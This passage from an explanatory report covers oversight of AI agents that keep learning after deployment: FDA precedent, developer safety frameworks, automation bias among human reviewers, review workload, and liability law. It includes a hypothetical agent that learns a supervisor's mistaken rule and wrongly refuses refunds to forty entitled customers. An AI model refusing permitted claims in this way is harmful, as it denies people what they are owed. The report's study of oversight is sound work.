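Caption Guidance is more a precedent for planned improvement by a manufacturer than for a device that learns by itself from each patient. The FDA's approach works well when someone can state the change precisely, for example "retrain the software to support a second model of probe", and say what result would count as success. An instruction to "learn whatever this hospital's doctors teach it" can't meet that standard. A developer of learning agents could still borrow the practice of fixing the tests and pass marks before seeing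 the update, which prevents a team from relaxing the criteria for a version it already wants to release.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

Large AI developers also have voluntary frameworks that commit them to testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. These frameworks have generally required new tests in response to the developer's own actions. In the versions in force in mid-2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and significant changes in how people could use a model, such as permission to fine-tune it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment after a large increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

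Central updates by OpenAI to a learning agent could have triggered new tests under the first framework, and the six-month rule would have caught some gradual change. But neither explicitly required new tests when one customer's copy gained an ability from its own notes or training. Developers revise these documents often, so a firm that depends on such tests should check what triggers them in the current version. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are voluntary too, and that market pressure will persuade only some developers to follow them.

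### Whether human approval works

All of these arrangements depend on people noticing when something is wrong, and research on automated advice gives reason to doubt that they reliably will. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

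These percentages don't apply directly to lesson review, because an X-ray differs from a proposed lesson and the radiologists had no test results to consult. But a lesson reviewer is in a similar position, where the system presents a finished answer with a plausible reason and the reviewer has to find grounds to disagree. Experience reduced the problem but didn't remove it, which matters if a business has a junior employee approve lessons because the senior staff are busy.

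Human oversight is harder when there is more to review. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of the warnings that hospital software gives doctors about risky prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. However, people who dismiss dozens of unnecessary warnings a day can easily dismiss an important one too.

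An agent that learns from every corrected case would create the same conditions. If each of the vendor's 500 shops produces 12 proposed lessons a day, its reviewers will have 6,000 to check. At two minutes each, that would take 200 hours a day, the work of 25 full-time employees. The vendor will be tempted to let a language model do most of the reviewing. That may be sensible for routine lessons, but the language model that judged memories in Xiong and colleagues' experiments sometimes rejected good ones.

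A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch faulty lessons by planting some among the real ones. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her detection rate is about 60%, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. Adding such a reviewer to the gate in the first illustration would reduce the weekly chance of an unnoticed regression from 1% to 0.4%, and the yearly chance from 41% to 19%. These figures assume she catches the same share of the faults that the automatic tests miss, which are likely to be the subtle ones.

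Reviewers also need the authority to stop an update when they suspect a fault, without first proving what is wrong. Some expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway.

### Who is answerable for a learned fault

Suppose a supervisor at the shop wrongly tells the agent to count the thirty days from the order date, and the agent refuses refunds to forty customers who were entitled to them. The shop is responsible to those customers. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. Its reasoning did not depend on whether the chatbot had been programmed with the error or had learned it.

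Responsibility is harder to divide between the shop and the vendor. The supervisor caused the fault, but the vendor designed an agent that turned one employee's remark into a rule without checking it against the written policy. If the vendor also passed the lesson to its other customers, a second shop would suffer from a correction it never saw. The vendor would bear the most responsibility in that case, because only it chose to share the lesson and could have tested it first.

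Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Everyday corrections probably wouldn't count as substantial modifications if the provider had planned for such learning, because the Act excludes changes determined in advance. The provider would then keep its duties for what its customers taught the system. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. One recital adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But the directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a customer who was refused a refund.

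For most business agents, the contract will determine who pays. It can assign the cost of a bad correction to whoever made it only if the parties can find out who that was. In the shop's case, they need the link from the lesson to the trace and the supervisor's remark, which the harness had to save at the first step of the release gate. If the vendor has trained the model's weights on the remark along with thousands of others, the records may still show that it was in the training data, but probably not that it caused the forty refusals.
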